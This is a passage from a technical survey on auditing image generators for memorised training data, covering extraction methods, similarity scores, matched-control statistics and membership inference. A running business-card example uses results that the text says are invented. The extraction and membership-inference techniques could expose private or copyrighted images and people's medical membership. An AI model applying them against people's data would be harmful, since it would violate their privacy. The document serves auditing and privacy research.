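| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF removed duplicates before training. This may explain why these models produced almost no exact copies, although the captions were also chosen for a different model. Copies with one changing region were less affected, probably because removing duplicates missed their sources. Two pictures of the same room with different carpets do not usually count as duplicates.

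OpenJourney and Realistic Vision, which third parties fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1, reproduced many of the same images as the original. An audit of a customised model should therefore start with the prompts known to extract images from its base model.

Webster entered about 100 prompts into Midjourney by hand, varied the number of steps and found 15 copies. Midjourney does not disclose its training data, but because it reproduces the same web images as models trained on LAION, it probably trained on much of the same material. Webster concludes that real systems appear to copy very rarely, though his method would have missed some copies because a slightly different crop was enough to prevent a match.

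### Templates and ordinary prompts

Anyone without access to training captions has to guess their wording. Yarkoni and colleagues showed that reasonable guesses can work for the product photographs that print-on-demand shops reuse. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "area rug" and "shower curtain", mostly from these shops' category pages as they stood in March 2021, shortly before the last web crawl that contributed to Stable Diffusion's training data.

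The researchers added one of six descriptions to each phrase, giving prompts like "Floral iPhone Case", and generated 25 to 50 pictures per prompt. To ignore the design and compare the rest of the picture, they masked the product with segmentation software and looked for pictures whose remaining parts had a CLIP similarity above 0.95. They treated even a group of two as suspicious. They also inspected pictures by eye and traced sources with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool.

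Yarkoni and colleagues identified 67 templates in 11,400 pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one. The earlier audit had needed 175 million pictures to find 109 images. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a template is a background or layout that can appear with any design, and Yarkoni and colleagues targeted a type of image already known to be vulnerable. Still, knowing which websites supplied the training data can evidently replace much of the computing and the need for access to the data itself.

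Checking for agreement across seeds would have missed part of this copying. Some templates appeared in fewer than ten pictures, and some in only one. Other pictures combined parts of two or three sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. To check their labels, Yarkoni and colleagues showed 70 volunteers source photographs next to generated pictures, and the volunteers' answers supported the labels.

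People do type prompts like these. Of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, 12,706 contained one of the product phrases, as did 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. The researchers picked 35 short examples and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15 reproduced a template. Short prompts are probably the most likely to do so, because they contain little besides the phrase. The result is therefore not an overall rate, but it shows that users can receive copies without trying to. Some of those copies include the faces of real human models, which is a reason for auditors to keep the prompts and pictures private.

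Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, proposed a finer way to classify partial copies. Their program separates a picture's main subject from its background, then compares the whole picture, the subject and the background with a training image. It labels the picture a verbatim copy if the whole matches, a foreground copy if only the subject does, and a background copy if only the background does. The distinction matters because copying a protected character is usually more serious than copying a plain wall behind it.

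They applied it to 500 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 20 pictures generated from a single prompt could match up to 17 different training images. An auditor should therefore search for several sources behind a prompt, even after finding one obvious match.

The foreground labels could count unrelated subjects as matches. To compare subjects, the program blanks out the background in both pictures and measures how similar the results are. If the subject covers a tenth of each picture, most of the area is blank in both, and blank areas agree perfectly. Di and colleagues compensate only where the subject is extremely small or fills almost the whole picture. For a telephone number, cropping both pictures to the digits would avoid the problem.

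### Searching without captions

Two recent methods find candidates without any prompt, but they require control over the sampling process. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a method that starts with any picture, adds noise up to a chosen level, removes it all, then repeats the cycle on the result up to 10,000 times with an empty prompt. Most pictures drift as the cycles go on, but occasionally successive cycles return almost the same picture hundreds or thousands of times.

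One run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept producing a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then switched to a room with a white couch. The pictures on the walls kept changing while the room stayed the same. Reverse image search found both rooms on sites that sell wall art, where sellers insert different artworks into one photograph.

The amount of noise determines which images the process produces. With little noise, it gets stuck on blank or striped images that are not copies of anything. Moderate noise recovered brand logos and the placeholder graphics that websites show when a photograph is missing. Heavier noise recovered product photographs and furnished rooms. Moderate noise therefore suits an auditor looking for lettering, though every candidate image still needs checking against a source.

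Sharma and Martiniani also started runs with a prompt and then removed it, to see how long the picture lasted. They used five prompts known to trigger copies, with five seeds each. For each of two prompts, four of the five runs kept the stored image through 1,000 further cycles. For another prompt, one run did, and for the remaining two, none did. Runs with a guessed prompt for a famous album cover produced only a rough likeness, which disappeared within a few cycles. A picture that survives is therefore a strong candidate for memorisation, but one that fades may also have been memorised.

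The experiments together took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The method does not work through ordinary commercial services, because they return only finished pictures. Nobody has measured what share of a model's stored images it finds.

The other method steers generation towards pictures that look like training data. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, start from a membership test, which estimates from the network's errors whether it trained on a given image. They convert the estimate into a direction that the sampling program can follow:

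$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\text{member} \mid x_t)$$

The last term points towards images that the test scores as more likely to be members, and $s$ sets its strength. This is the same idea as prompt guidance, with "was in the training set" in place of the prompt.

At first, pushing the model hard towards images with high membership scores produced poor pictures that scored well without reproducing training images. Mei and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the signal over four altered versions of each picture, with changed colours, size or position, or with a piece cut out. They extracted hundreds of images within 131,072 generations, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and small models trained on standard research collections. Because the method selects for high membership scores, a high score cannot confirm an extraction, and confirmation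 requires the original images.

### Completing an image from its beginning

Some newer generators predict a picture as a sequence of tokens, as the first section mentioned. Such a model, called autoregressive, assigns a picture a probability that is a product of predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

Each token $t_n$ depends on those before it. An attacker who supplies the first few tokens of a training image can ask the model for the rest. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, did this with three models trained on ImageNet, a labelled photograph collection:

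1. They fed whole training images into the model and measured how well it predicted each token from the ones before it. One pass per image was enough.
2. They kept the five best-predicted images in each of the 1,000 categories, which gave 5,000 candidates.
3. They gave the model the first tokens of each candidate, the prefix, and let it generate the remainder, always choosing the likeliest token where the design allowed it.
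4. They counted a result as memorised if it scored at least 0.75 on SSCD against the original.

VAR-d30 reproduced 698 of the 5,000 images. RAR-XXL reproduced 36, and MAR-H, which uses a small diffusion network to produce its tokens, reproduced five. Smaller versions of the same models reproduced none.

A prefix makes extraction easier for much the same reason that a specific caption does. An ImageNet category covers about 1,300 training images, so the category name alone leaves many possible pictures. The tokens for a few hundred pixels may fit only one of them, and the best prediction for the next token is then whatever came next in that image. Each correct token narrows the choice further. Choosing the most likely token also removes the randomness that would otherwise lead the model away from a stored picture. A diffusion model given only a prompt starts from random noise, which contains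 no information about any training image.

Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted 698 images from 5,000 generations, and they contrast this with the earlier audit of Stable Diffusion, which needed 175 million generations to find 50. The comparison greatly overstates the difference because their attack starts from the training images. The definition in the first section does not allow an extraction procedure to receive the target image, and this one receives part of it. That part can help substantially. VAR-d30 predicts a picture from a coarse version to a fine one, so its first tokens amount to a very rough thumbnail of the original.

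The best evidence that the models had stored the pictures is that the method reproduced none of the comparison photographs from outside the training set. A prefix alone was therefore not enough to reproduce a picture.

The method suits testers who already suspect a particular source. With an autoregressive model, the tester could supply the part of the stock photograph that comes before the telephone number in the token sequence and see whether the model fills in the right digits. A photograph of a new, unpublished card would be the control. A model that builds pictures from coarse to fine would need a different test, because its first tokens cover the whole card, including a blurred version of the number.

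### Current open and commercial systems

There is much less evidence for newer models. Di and colleagues ran the 500 known trigger prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and found little copying. They caution that Stable Diffusion 3 may have different trigger prompts, since all 500 came from research on an older model. The test could therefore miss many memorised images.

Yarkoni and colleagues tried their successful product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX schnell and Midjourney v6.1. They found recognisable templates in all three, but fewer than in older models. Some Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures contained only traces of a template, such as a person in the pose of a known product photograph. They could recognise the pose only because an older model had reproduced the template more completely. These examples may be the most useful evidence on recent open models, but they don't show how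 often the models reproduce templates.

None of these audits tested the current generators from OpenAI or Google. Those are harder to audit because the companies do not publish their training data, so nobody outside can list the most duplicated captions, and a match found by web search shows only that a picture exists online. Many services also rewrite prompts, which may weaken or strengthen a short trigger phrase. Most hide the intermediate steps, which rules out one-step and cyclic methods. Even Mei and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tested nothing newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and small research models.

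Current systems might produce fewer exact copies because developers now commonly remove duplicates from their training data, or more because larger networks can store more. No published figure shows which effect is larger. Even a very low rate would matter because people make so many images. If one in a million contained a copy, the four billion made each week with OpenAI's products would include about 4,000 such images.

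Seed agreement can still be checked on any service that returns several pictures for the same prompt, but it cannot prove that copying is absent. If 500 pictures contain no copy, the true copying rate for that prompt could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, and the result does not apply to other prompts.

### Seed agreement on the business card

The tester generates 500 cards from the user's original request and another 500 from the listing title, "plumber business card template". Within each set, the final prompt sent to the generator must be identical, and it must not contain the number, so that the generator cannot copy the number from its input.

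Reading the digits is a more sensitive test than comparing the pictures. If the model always got the area code right and generated the other seven digits at random, the chance that any two of 500 cards would share a number is about 1 in 64, and the chance for any three is about 1 in 3 million. The threshold of ten matching pictures guards against false matches from similar backgrounds, and is far stricter than necessary for telephone numbers.

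Picture distance can also class two pictures as near-copies when they show different numbers. Suppose two cards have the same layout but different numbers, each printed in a box of 150 by 15 pixels on a picture of 512 by 512. If a quarter of the pixels in the box are black on one card and white on the other, the distance over the whole picture is only about 0.05, well within the limit of 0.15 for a near-copy. The largest tile distance is between about 0.13 and 0.17, depending on where the edge of a tile crosses the number, so even the tile method may not separate the cards.

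The tester therefore groups the cards by layout first and then reads the number on every card. The results below are invented.

| Prompt | Cards in the largest near-identical group | Cards in that group with the original number | Other cards with the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 21 of 500 | 19 | 0 |
| The listing title | 140 of 500 | 118 | 0 |

The original request produces the number on 3.8% of cards, consistent with the earlier result of two in fifty. With the listing title, the rate rises to 23.6%, as expected if the title is close to the training caption. Both groups are well above the threshold of ten.

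The last column helps distinguish a stored photograph from a general placeholder. A general placeholder number should also appear on cards with other layouts, but this one appears on none of the 839 other cards. Its true rate there is probably below 0.4%, so the digits seem to be specific to one layout.

On 24 cards, the layout matches the original but the number differs. If those numbers are garbled versions of the original, the model has probably stored the digits imperfectly or its decoder has blurred them. If they are clean, unrelated numbers, the model has stored the layout more accurately than the digits.

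So far the tester has compared the cards only with one another. To judge whether they are copies of the stock photograph, the tester also needs to know how closely they resemble it and how closely a card would resemble it by chance.

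## Deciding whether a match is a copy: similarity scores and matched controls

In the invented example, the tester compares a group of near-identical business cards with a stock photograph. Several measures can score the resemblance, but many studies of memorisation do not estimate how high the score would be if the model had never stored the source.

### Pixel distance and its corrections

Pixel distance, defined in the first section, compares two pictures value by value. It works well for exact copies, and the Stable Diffusion examples that Nasr and colleagues show all lie within 0.05 of their originals. But a small shift can produce a large distance even when the picture is a copy. Stable Diffusion trained on a random square cut from each non-square picture, so a checker has to compare the generated picture with the original at every alignment.

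Pixel distance also falsely matches pictures with little detail. When Nasr and colleagues applied the strict limit of 0.05 to small models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies or green landscapes. The tiled distance from the previous section cannot rule out these matches when every tile shows only sky.

Their solution was a separate threshold for each generated picture. They divided the distance between the generated picture $\hat{x}$ and a training image $x$ by half the average distance from $\hat{x}$ to its 50 nearest training images, the set $S$:

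$$\ell(\hat{x},x) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{0.5 \times \frac{1}{50}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)}$$

A low ratio means that one training image is much closer than the others. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as far from many others, which gives a ratio of about 2. Another generated image was 0.07 from its nearest training image but more than 0.2 from almost all the rest, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.7. The second image was the copy, although it was farther from its nearest training image than the sky was.

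This correction fails for heavily repeated images, as does the similar criterion that Gu and colleagues used. If the training set contains 400 copies of the stock photograph, the 50 nearest neighbours of a copied card are all copies of that photograph, and the ratio is about 2, the same as for the sky. The tester has to remove duplicates from the comparison set before computing the ratio.

### Copy-detection scores

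Copy-detection networks such as SSCD can match images despite cropping, recolouring and added logos, which make pixel distance unreliable. SSCD turns each image into a vector and scores a pair by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers use different thresholds for calling a pair a copy: Somepalli and colleagues used 0.5, *Finding NeMo* used 0.7, and Kowalczuk and colleagues used 0.75.

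The highest of these thresholds, 0.75, has the best support. The network's makers recommend it because, on a standard test collection, 90% of the pairs scoring above it were real copies. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a training collection for image generators, checked random pairs by eye and found near-duplicates above 0.75 and pictures that were only related below it.

Pictures that contain text were the exception. Two bar charts made from one template, with different titles and data, scored 0.92. Two images with the same portrait and different quotations scored 0.91. Two business cards with the same layout and different telephone numbers would probably score about as high, so SSCD can help identify a copied layout but not a copied number.

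*MONET* also used perceptual hashing, which shrinks each picture to a greyscale thumbnail 32 pixels square, reduces it to 64 bits, and counts the bits that differ between two pictures. This method told apart the bar charts, which differed by 20 bits, but not the quotations, which differed by 4. It also gave almost identical codes to unrelated small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee and a coffee mug. On such a thumbnail, a number measuring 150 by 15 pixels on a 512-pixel card becomes a smear nine pixels long and one high.

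High overall resemblance does not show that any particular part of a picture came from the source. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), which studies how generators handle culturally familiar images, compared a standard 0-to-5 rating of resemblance with a measure of how much local content a picture reuses. Among pictures rated 5, measured reuse ranged from 0.04 to 0.93.

### Comparing the digits

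To check whether a number was copied, a tester should crop the picture to the number, read it, and compare the digits. An exact match is the strictest test, but one blurred digit is enough to fail it. Edit distance is less strict. It counts the fewest single-character changes, additions or deletions needed to turn one string into the other.

Accepting near matches makes chance matches more common. The earlier figure of 1 in 8 million, for an invented number with the right area code, assumes an exact match. If the tester accepts one wrong digit, the chance rises to about 1 in 130,000, and if the tester accepts up to two, it rises to about 1 in 4,800. The tester should therefore choose the tolerance before reading any cards.

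In the previous section, 24 cards had the common layout but not the original number. If 17 of those numbers differ from the original in only one or two digits, they are almost certainly damaged copies, because an invented number would be that close only about once in 4,800 cards. The other seven could be inventions, or copies too damaged to recognise.

### Whether text survives when a model copies the layout

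Most of the copying that researchers have measured is inexact. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,826 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts known to trigger memorised images. Only 39 (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced just five images. Most of the other copying was of layouts.

Even the 39 may not have contained the right text. Majhi and Bagchi measured pixel distance on versions of the pictures 64 and 32 pixels wide. At those sizes, a business card's telephone number would cover at most 19 by 2 pixels. Their SSCD comparison started from pictures 128 pixels wide, in which the digits would be less than four pixels high. The study was not designed to measure small text, and no published audit appears to have counted how often text survives in a copied layout.

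The causes of memorisation described earlier suggest that models should reproduce large lettering, such as a poster's title, more often than small print. The number on the stock photograph repeats as often as the card's border, but it covers far fewer pixels.

Text is also likely to be lost early when copying weakens. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures in which Yarkoni and colleagues found only traces of a template are unlikely to have kept ten digits in order.

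### Relabelling real images to test a whole model

A similarity score of 0.6 means little unless we know what scores pictures get without memorisation. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, raise this objection to the scores used in intellectual property disputes. They instead compare whole sets of works, which can show that a generator's output differs from human art in general but not whether any one picture is a copy.

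Majhi and Bagchi build the missing comparison in two ways. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what the results would look like if the model had memorised nothing. The method for testing a whole model uses two equal groups of real images, one from the training set and one held out from it. If the model has stored no particular image, its outputs may resemble both groups, but they should not tend to be closer to individual images in the training group.

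1. Count the generated pictures that are near-copies of a training image, and subtract the number that are near-copies of a held-out image.
2. Mix the two groups of real images, relabel a random half of them as "training", and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat the relabelling $B$ times, and let $b$ be the number of times that the difference is at least as large as the real one.
4. Calculate the p-value, $p = (1+b)/(1+B)$.

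The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 29 small generators whose copying they could count directly. The count of near-copies flagged all four generators that copied heavily and none of the 24 that copied essentially nothing. The remaining generator was a borderline case.

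A looser measure, the share of generated pictures whose nearest real image comes from the training set, flagged seven of the 24 models. Their pictures were skewed towards the training data, but the models had not reproduced any of it. The relabelling must therefore be used with a measure that responds only to near-copies.

An older test for copying did worse, flagging 10 of the 24. It checks whether generated pictures lie closer to the training set than held-out pictures do, which can be true even of a model that has never seen the training set. Majhi and Bagchi demonstrated this with artificial data and a model whose output was more typical than the real data. That output lay closer to every real example, in the training set or not. The older test gave overwhelming evidence of copying, while relabelling gave $p = 0.91$.

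Relabelling is exact only if the training images were chosen at random, as they can be in an experiment. Nobody held out a random sample for Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi had to use training images that the model had not memorised and assume that they were comparable.

The method also cannot detect the copying of a single photograph, which matters for the business card. If a model copies only one photograph, half of all relabellings put that photograph in the training group, so $p$ is about 0.5 however many times the model copies it. With five copied photographs, all five stay in the training group in only about 3% of relabellings, and with ten in about 0.1%. This fits an experiment in which Majhi and Bagchi planted copies among 500 pictures from a model that copied nothing. Counting near-copies detected ten planted copies of ten different images in every trial, but five in only some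 trials.

### Matched controls for a single image

A single suspected image leaves nothing to relabel, so Majhi and Bagchi instead compared it with control images that the model had not memorised. They took their suspects from MemBench, a public list of prompts that trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used the 61 images whose originals were still online. For each image, they generated a set of pictures from its prompts, typically about 21, and scored it by the median SSCD similarity between those pictures and the original. The controls were training images with heavily repeated captions, from which they generated pictures with the same settings.

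Pictures generated from a caption often resemble the caption's own image more than they resemble random images, even without memorisation, because the caption describes the image. A picture generated from "red barn in snow" will look more like a photograph of a red barn than like a photograph of a shoe. When Majhi and Bagchi used this greater resemblance as a test for memorisation, it wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, about a quarter.

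A fair comparison tests the controls in the same way as the images suspected of being memorised, by measuring how closely pictures generated from each control's caption resemble that control's own image. The typical similarity for the controls was only 0.05.

A subtler mistake made the controls look too uniform. Majhi and Bagchi pooled single pictures from many control captions, drew sets of 21 at random, and took the median of each set. Mixing captions averages out the differences between them, so these medians had a standard deviation of 0.016, against 0.050 when each median came from a single caption. This version certified 47 of the 61 suspects, while the correct version certified 36. Having many control captions is therefore more important in an audit than having many pictures from each.

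With 61 suspects, some would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Majhi and Bagchi therefore controlled the false-discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{61},$$

and certifies the $k$ images with the smallest values. On average, at most 5% of the images certified in this way are false alarms, which is fewer than two among 36.

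| Rule | Benchmark images flagged, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Any picture scoring above 0.5, no controls | 39 |
| Median score, 61 control captions | 32 |
| Median score, 300 control captions | 36 |
| Median score, 300 control captions, less strict correction | 44 |
| Highest score of 12 pictures, compared with controls' highest scores | 46 |

The fixed rule of 0.5 did reasonably well here, since only one of the 2,365 control pictures exceeded it. It also flagged nine images that the median audit missed. Typically about 7% of the pictures for those nine scored above 0.5, so most of the nine were real copies that appeared only occasionally, which a median ignores. The main weakness of the fixed rule is that its error rate is unknown until someone runs controls, and it might produce many more false alarms on another model. The method in the last row of the table is sensitive to occasional copies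 and has a known error rate, so it suits an investigator who began with one odd picture.

Some of the 25 images that the median audit did not certify are probably memorised too weakly for this test to detect. All 25 scored below the highest control, but as a group they scored somewhat above the controls. The same method also gives a stricter test of techniques meant to reduce copying, which a later section covers.

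A control has to match the suspected copy in subject as well as in procedure. In the Stable Diffusion 2 test described in the first section, most prompts concerned flooring. When Majhi and Bagchi scored each generated picture against all the candidate photographs, 189 of 197 prompts stood out from the controls. But the control captions were generic, and an ordinary flooring caption might also produce a picture that resembles one of many flooring photographs. Majhi and Bagchi therefore present this result as descriptive, with no guaranteed error rate.

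### The conformal test and predictable text

Cooper and colleagues set out the same idea as a general test for text that a language model may have memorised. A tester takes $N$ controls, gives each one a score by the procedure used for the suspected item, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

The test is called conformal, after a branch of statistics that turns ranks into error rates. If the suspect is the same kind of item as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, so the chance that it comes first is $1/(N+1)$. This holds whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed.

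The argument holds only if the controls resemble the suspect in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score, and the tester fixes the prompts and the scoring before seeing any results. A tester who tries twenty prompts on the suspect and keeps the best one has to do the same for every control.

Cooper and colleagues used controls to check a common kind of evidence for memorisation, that a model continues a training text word for word. They gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and compared its next ten tokens with the real ones. The model reproduced those ten tokens for 7.54% of 5,000 passages from its training data, and for about 1.84% of 5,000 passages written after its training ended, which it could not have memorised. Predictable wording can therefore explain about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54), though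 the two rates do not show which ones.

When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens instead of ten, the rates fell to 0.74% and about 0.04%, so a long match was far stronger evidence of copying. The 24% figure comes from one language model and one kind of text, and nobody appears to have measured the equivalent share for strings in generated images. A ten-digit telephone number is harder to guess than ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose, unless it is a placeholder.

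A matched comparison also avoids counting text copied from the prompt as memorised. In the "repeat after me" experiment described earlier, the controls scored as high as the training passages, so no passage could have passed the test.

If the controls are less predictable than the suspect item, they score too low, and items that were not memorised are wrongly identified as copies. If some controls were in the training data, they may score high and hide real memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 supposedly new passages had been in the training data. When they removed those 12, the share of passages identified as memorised at the strictest setting rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

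Other researchers choose controls that were in the training data. To test a detection method, *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compared 94 memorised images with 94 training images that the model had not memorised. Such controls can show that a model reproduces an image more closely than it reproduces ordinary training images. The tester needs controls from outside the training set to conclude from a high score that an image was in that set.

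The same rules apply to the systematic count of copied telephone numbers proposed in an earlier section. Its second list should contain numbers with the same format and area codes, taken from cards published after the model's training data were collected.

### Ninety-nine controls for the business card

To test the plumber's card, the tester uses the complete caption from one print shop's page and decides in advance to make 50 pictures. The complete caption is more specific than the short listing title, which produced the original number on about 24% of cards in the previous section, so it is more likely to retrieve a stored photograph.

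For controls, the tester designs 99 new business cards, never publishes them, and writes a caption of the same style and length for each. The controls are for other trades, such as electricians and locksmiths, because a caption that mentions a plumber might retrieve the stock photograph. None of the captions contains a telephone number.

The fair score for each card is how many of its pictures show the most common number, whichever number that is, because the tester noticed the original number when it kept recurring. If the tester instead counted how often each control card's own number appeared, all 99 controls would almost certainly score zero, since the generator has never seen those numbers. Any placeholder that appeared on even one of the suspect's pictures would then seem remarkable.

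In this invented test, the stock photograph's caption produces the same number on 31 of 50 pictures. The best control reaches 3 of 50, with a placeholder that begins 555. No control scores as high as the suspect, so

$$p = \frac{1+0}{99+1} = 0.01$$

This result supports the claim that the model repeats one number far more often with this caption than with similar captions for cards that were not in its training data. The repeated number matches all ten digits on the stock photograph and does not appear in the input. The best explanation is that the training data included the photograph or a duplicate, and that the model stored the number.

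A p-value of 0.01 means that an ordinary caption would beat all 99 controls about once in 100 tests, not that there is a 1% chance that the number was invented. It does not depend on the margin, since 4 of 50 would also have given 0.01. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 controls and about 50,000 pictures.

The false-positive rate of 1 in 100 is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have written. A set could score low by chance and make the test too easy to pass. If the control captions are independent, the true false-positive rate is below about 3% for 95% of possible sets.

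The figure applies to one caption chosen in advance. If the tester ran the test on 20 unrelated stock photographs, the chance that at least one passed by luck could be as high as 20%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would correct for this, but with only 99 controls it would pass either none of the 20 or at least four. The smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and at a 5% false discovery rate the procedure's limit for 20 photographs reaches 0.01 only at the fourth rank.

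The test cannot show which of the 400 listings the model learned from, or whether the number belongs to a real plumber, because a designer's specimen number would score just as well. It is also weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive the number, since few of them type a print shop's complete caption.

A failed test does not show that a model has memorised nothing, because the result depends on the prompt. The user's original request produced the number on 19 of 500 cards, or about two in every 50. Suppose the tester repeats the test with this request and 99 equally short requests for other trades, and nine of those controls show some placeholder at least twice in 50 pictures. The p-value is then $(1+9)/(99+1) = 0.10$, which most testers would not treat as evidence of memorisation, even though the model and the photograph it stored are the same as before.

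## Membership inference: testing whether an image was in the training set

In the invented example, the generator kept repeating the number from one stock photograph of a business card, so that photograph or a duplicate of it was almost certainly in the training data. Suppose the designer who took it also has photographs of 300 other cards, none of which the generator reproduces, and wants to know whether the developer trained on those too. Membership inference tries to answer this from how the model handles each image.

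### Reasons to ask when nothing has been copied

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried membership inference on hospital discharge records, among other data, because whether someone's record was in the training set can itself be private. If a developer trained an image generator only on scans of patients with one disease, anyone who shows that a person's scan was in the training set learns the diagnosis, even if the generator never outputs the scan. Artists and photographers, by contrast, want to find out whether a company trained on their work without permission.

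We learn less about a model from a positive membership test than from a copy it produces. Nasr and colleagues tried both extraction and membership inference on small models trained on CIFAR-10. They could extract only 2.5% of the training images, but their membership test identified about 71% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of images outside the training set. Training therefore left a measurable trace of most images, even though very few could be extracted.

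### The denoising error

Training lowers a model's error on its training images, so the simplest test labels an image a member of the training set if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. For a diffusion model, this error is the training loss from the first section, computed for that image alone at one noise level $t$ and averaged over several draws of noise.

The choice of $t$ matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues got the best results with $t$ between 50 and 300 on a scale of 1,000. They suspect that with less noise the network can easily predict the added noise for any image, and that with more noise the task is too hard even for training images.

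A single threshold for all images works badly because the error depends much more on an image's content than on its membership. An image of a plain blue sky has a low error whether or not the model trained on it, and an image of a crowded street has a high error either way.

### Shadow models

The likelihood-ratio attack, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), solves this by working out what error to expect for each image separately:

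1. Train several models of the same kind as the target, each on a random half of the available images. These are called shadow models.
2. Measure the error on the suspect image in every shadow model, and separate the models that trained on the image from those that did not.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each of the two groups of errors.
4. Measure the target model's error on the image, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

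Suppose a street scene's error averages 0.030 in the shadow models trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and 0.036 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If its error in the target model is 0.031, the likelihood ratio is about 5 in favour of membership. An image of sky with an error of 0.010 would look much more like a member under the simple threshold test, but if its error is 0.010 in both groups of shadow models, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way.

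Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models this way and measured the error at $t=100$, which gave the 71% above. By Bayes' rule, a positive result from this test multiplies the odds of membership by 71. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the basic attack found only 7% of members. Averaging the error over more draws of noise, and over the image and its mirror image, raised that to 44%, so a positive result multiplied the odds by about 440.

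The most unusual images were the easiest to detect. The hardest were all duplicates, for which membership is poorly defined, because if a model trained on one of two identical pictures, the other will also test as a member. The 400 listings of the designer's stock photograph raise the same problem. As picture quality improved over the course of training, the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

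These are strong results, but few people can use the method on a large generator. It requires knowing the training procedure, having a comparable set of images, and training shadow models, and training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars. Most later tests are designed to work without shadow models.

### Predictions with and without the caption

One alternative is to compare the model with itself. According to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, the work behind a test called CLiD found that text-to-image models overfit the link between an image and its caption more than they overfit the image alone. That agrees with the evidence in an earlier section that specific captions cause copying. CLiD therefore measures how much the original caption $c_0$ helps the model to denoise the image, compared with a reduced caption $c$:

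$$\Delta = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_0) - \epsilon\rVert^2$$

The reduced caption can be empty or missing part of the text, and the tester averages the gap over several noise levels. A large gap suggests membership, because the model has learned to use that caption unusually well for that image.

Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, found that this gap mixes a useful signal with a useless one. Let $r$ be the error of the prediction with the original caption, and $\delta$ the change in the prediction when the caption changes. Then

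$$\Delta = 2\langle r,\delta\rangle + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The second term measures only how far the new caption moves the prediction, and it was almost the same for members and non-members. The first term measures whether the prediction moves in a direction that reduces the error. The paper's own test, LoFIT, uses only the first term, normalised as $\langle r,\delta\rangle/\lVert\delta\rVert$, and averages it over many alternative captions. A strongly negative value means that a small step towards another caption's prediction would have reduced the error. Training tends to make such easy improvements already, so fewer remain for members.

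Researchers usually compare these tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. On a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, Cha and colleagues got an AUC of 0.813 from the whole gap and 0.935 from LoFIT, using the same predictions for both.

Both tests need access to the network's noise predictions, and they work best with the caption used in training. When Cha and colleagues replaced the original captions with machine-written ones, LoFIT's AUC on the same fine-tuned model fell to 0.641. Someone who owns a photograph often doesn't know which caption the developer paired with it.

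### Tests that use only the pictures

Commercial services rarely reveal noise predictions, but some let users start from an image. Bohacek and Farid base their test on the finding that image-to-image generation stays closer to a training image than to a new one. The tester supplies the suspect image and a caption, and generates ten pictures at each of six strengths, from 0.02 to 1. DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two pictures look to people, measures each picture's distance from the original. A simple statistical classifier then uses the smallest distance at each strength to predict whether the image was in the training set.

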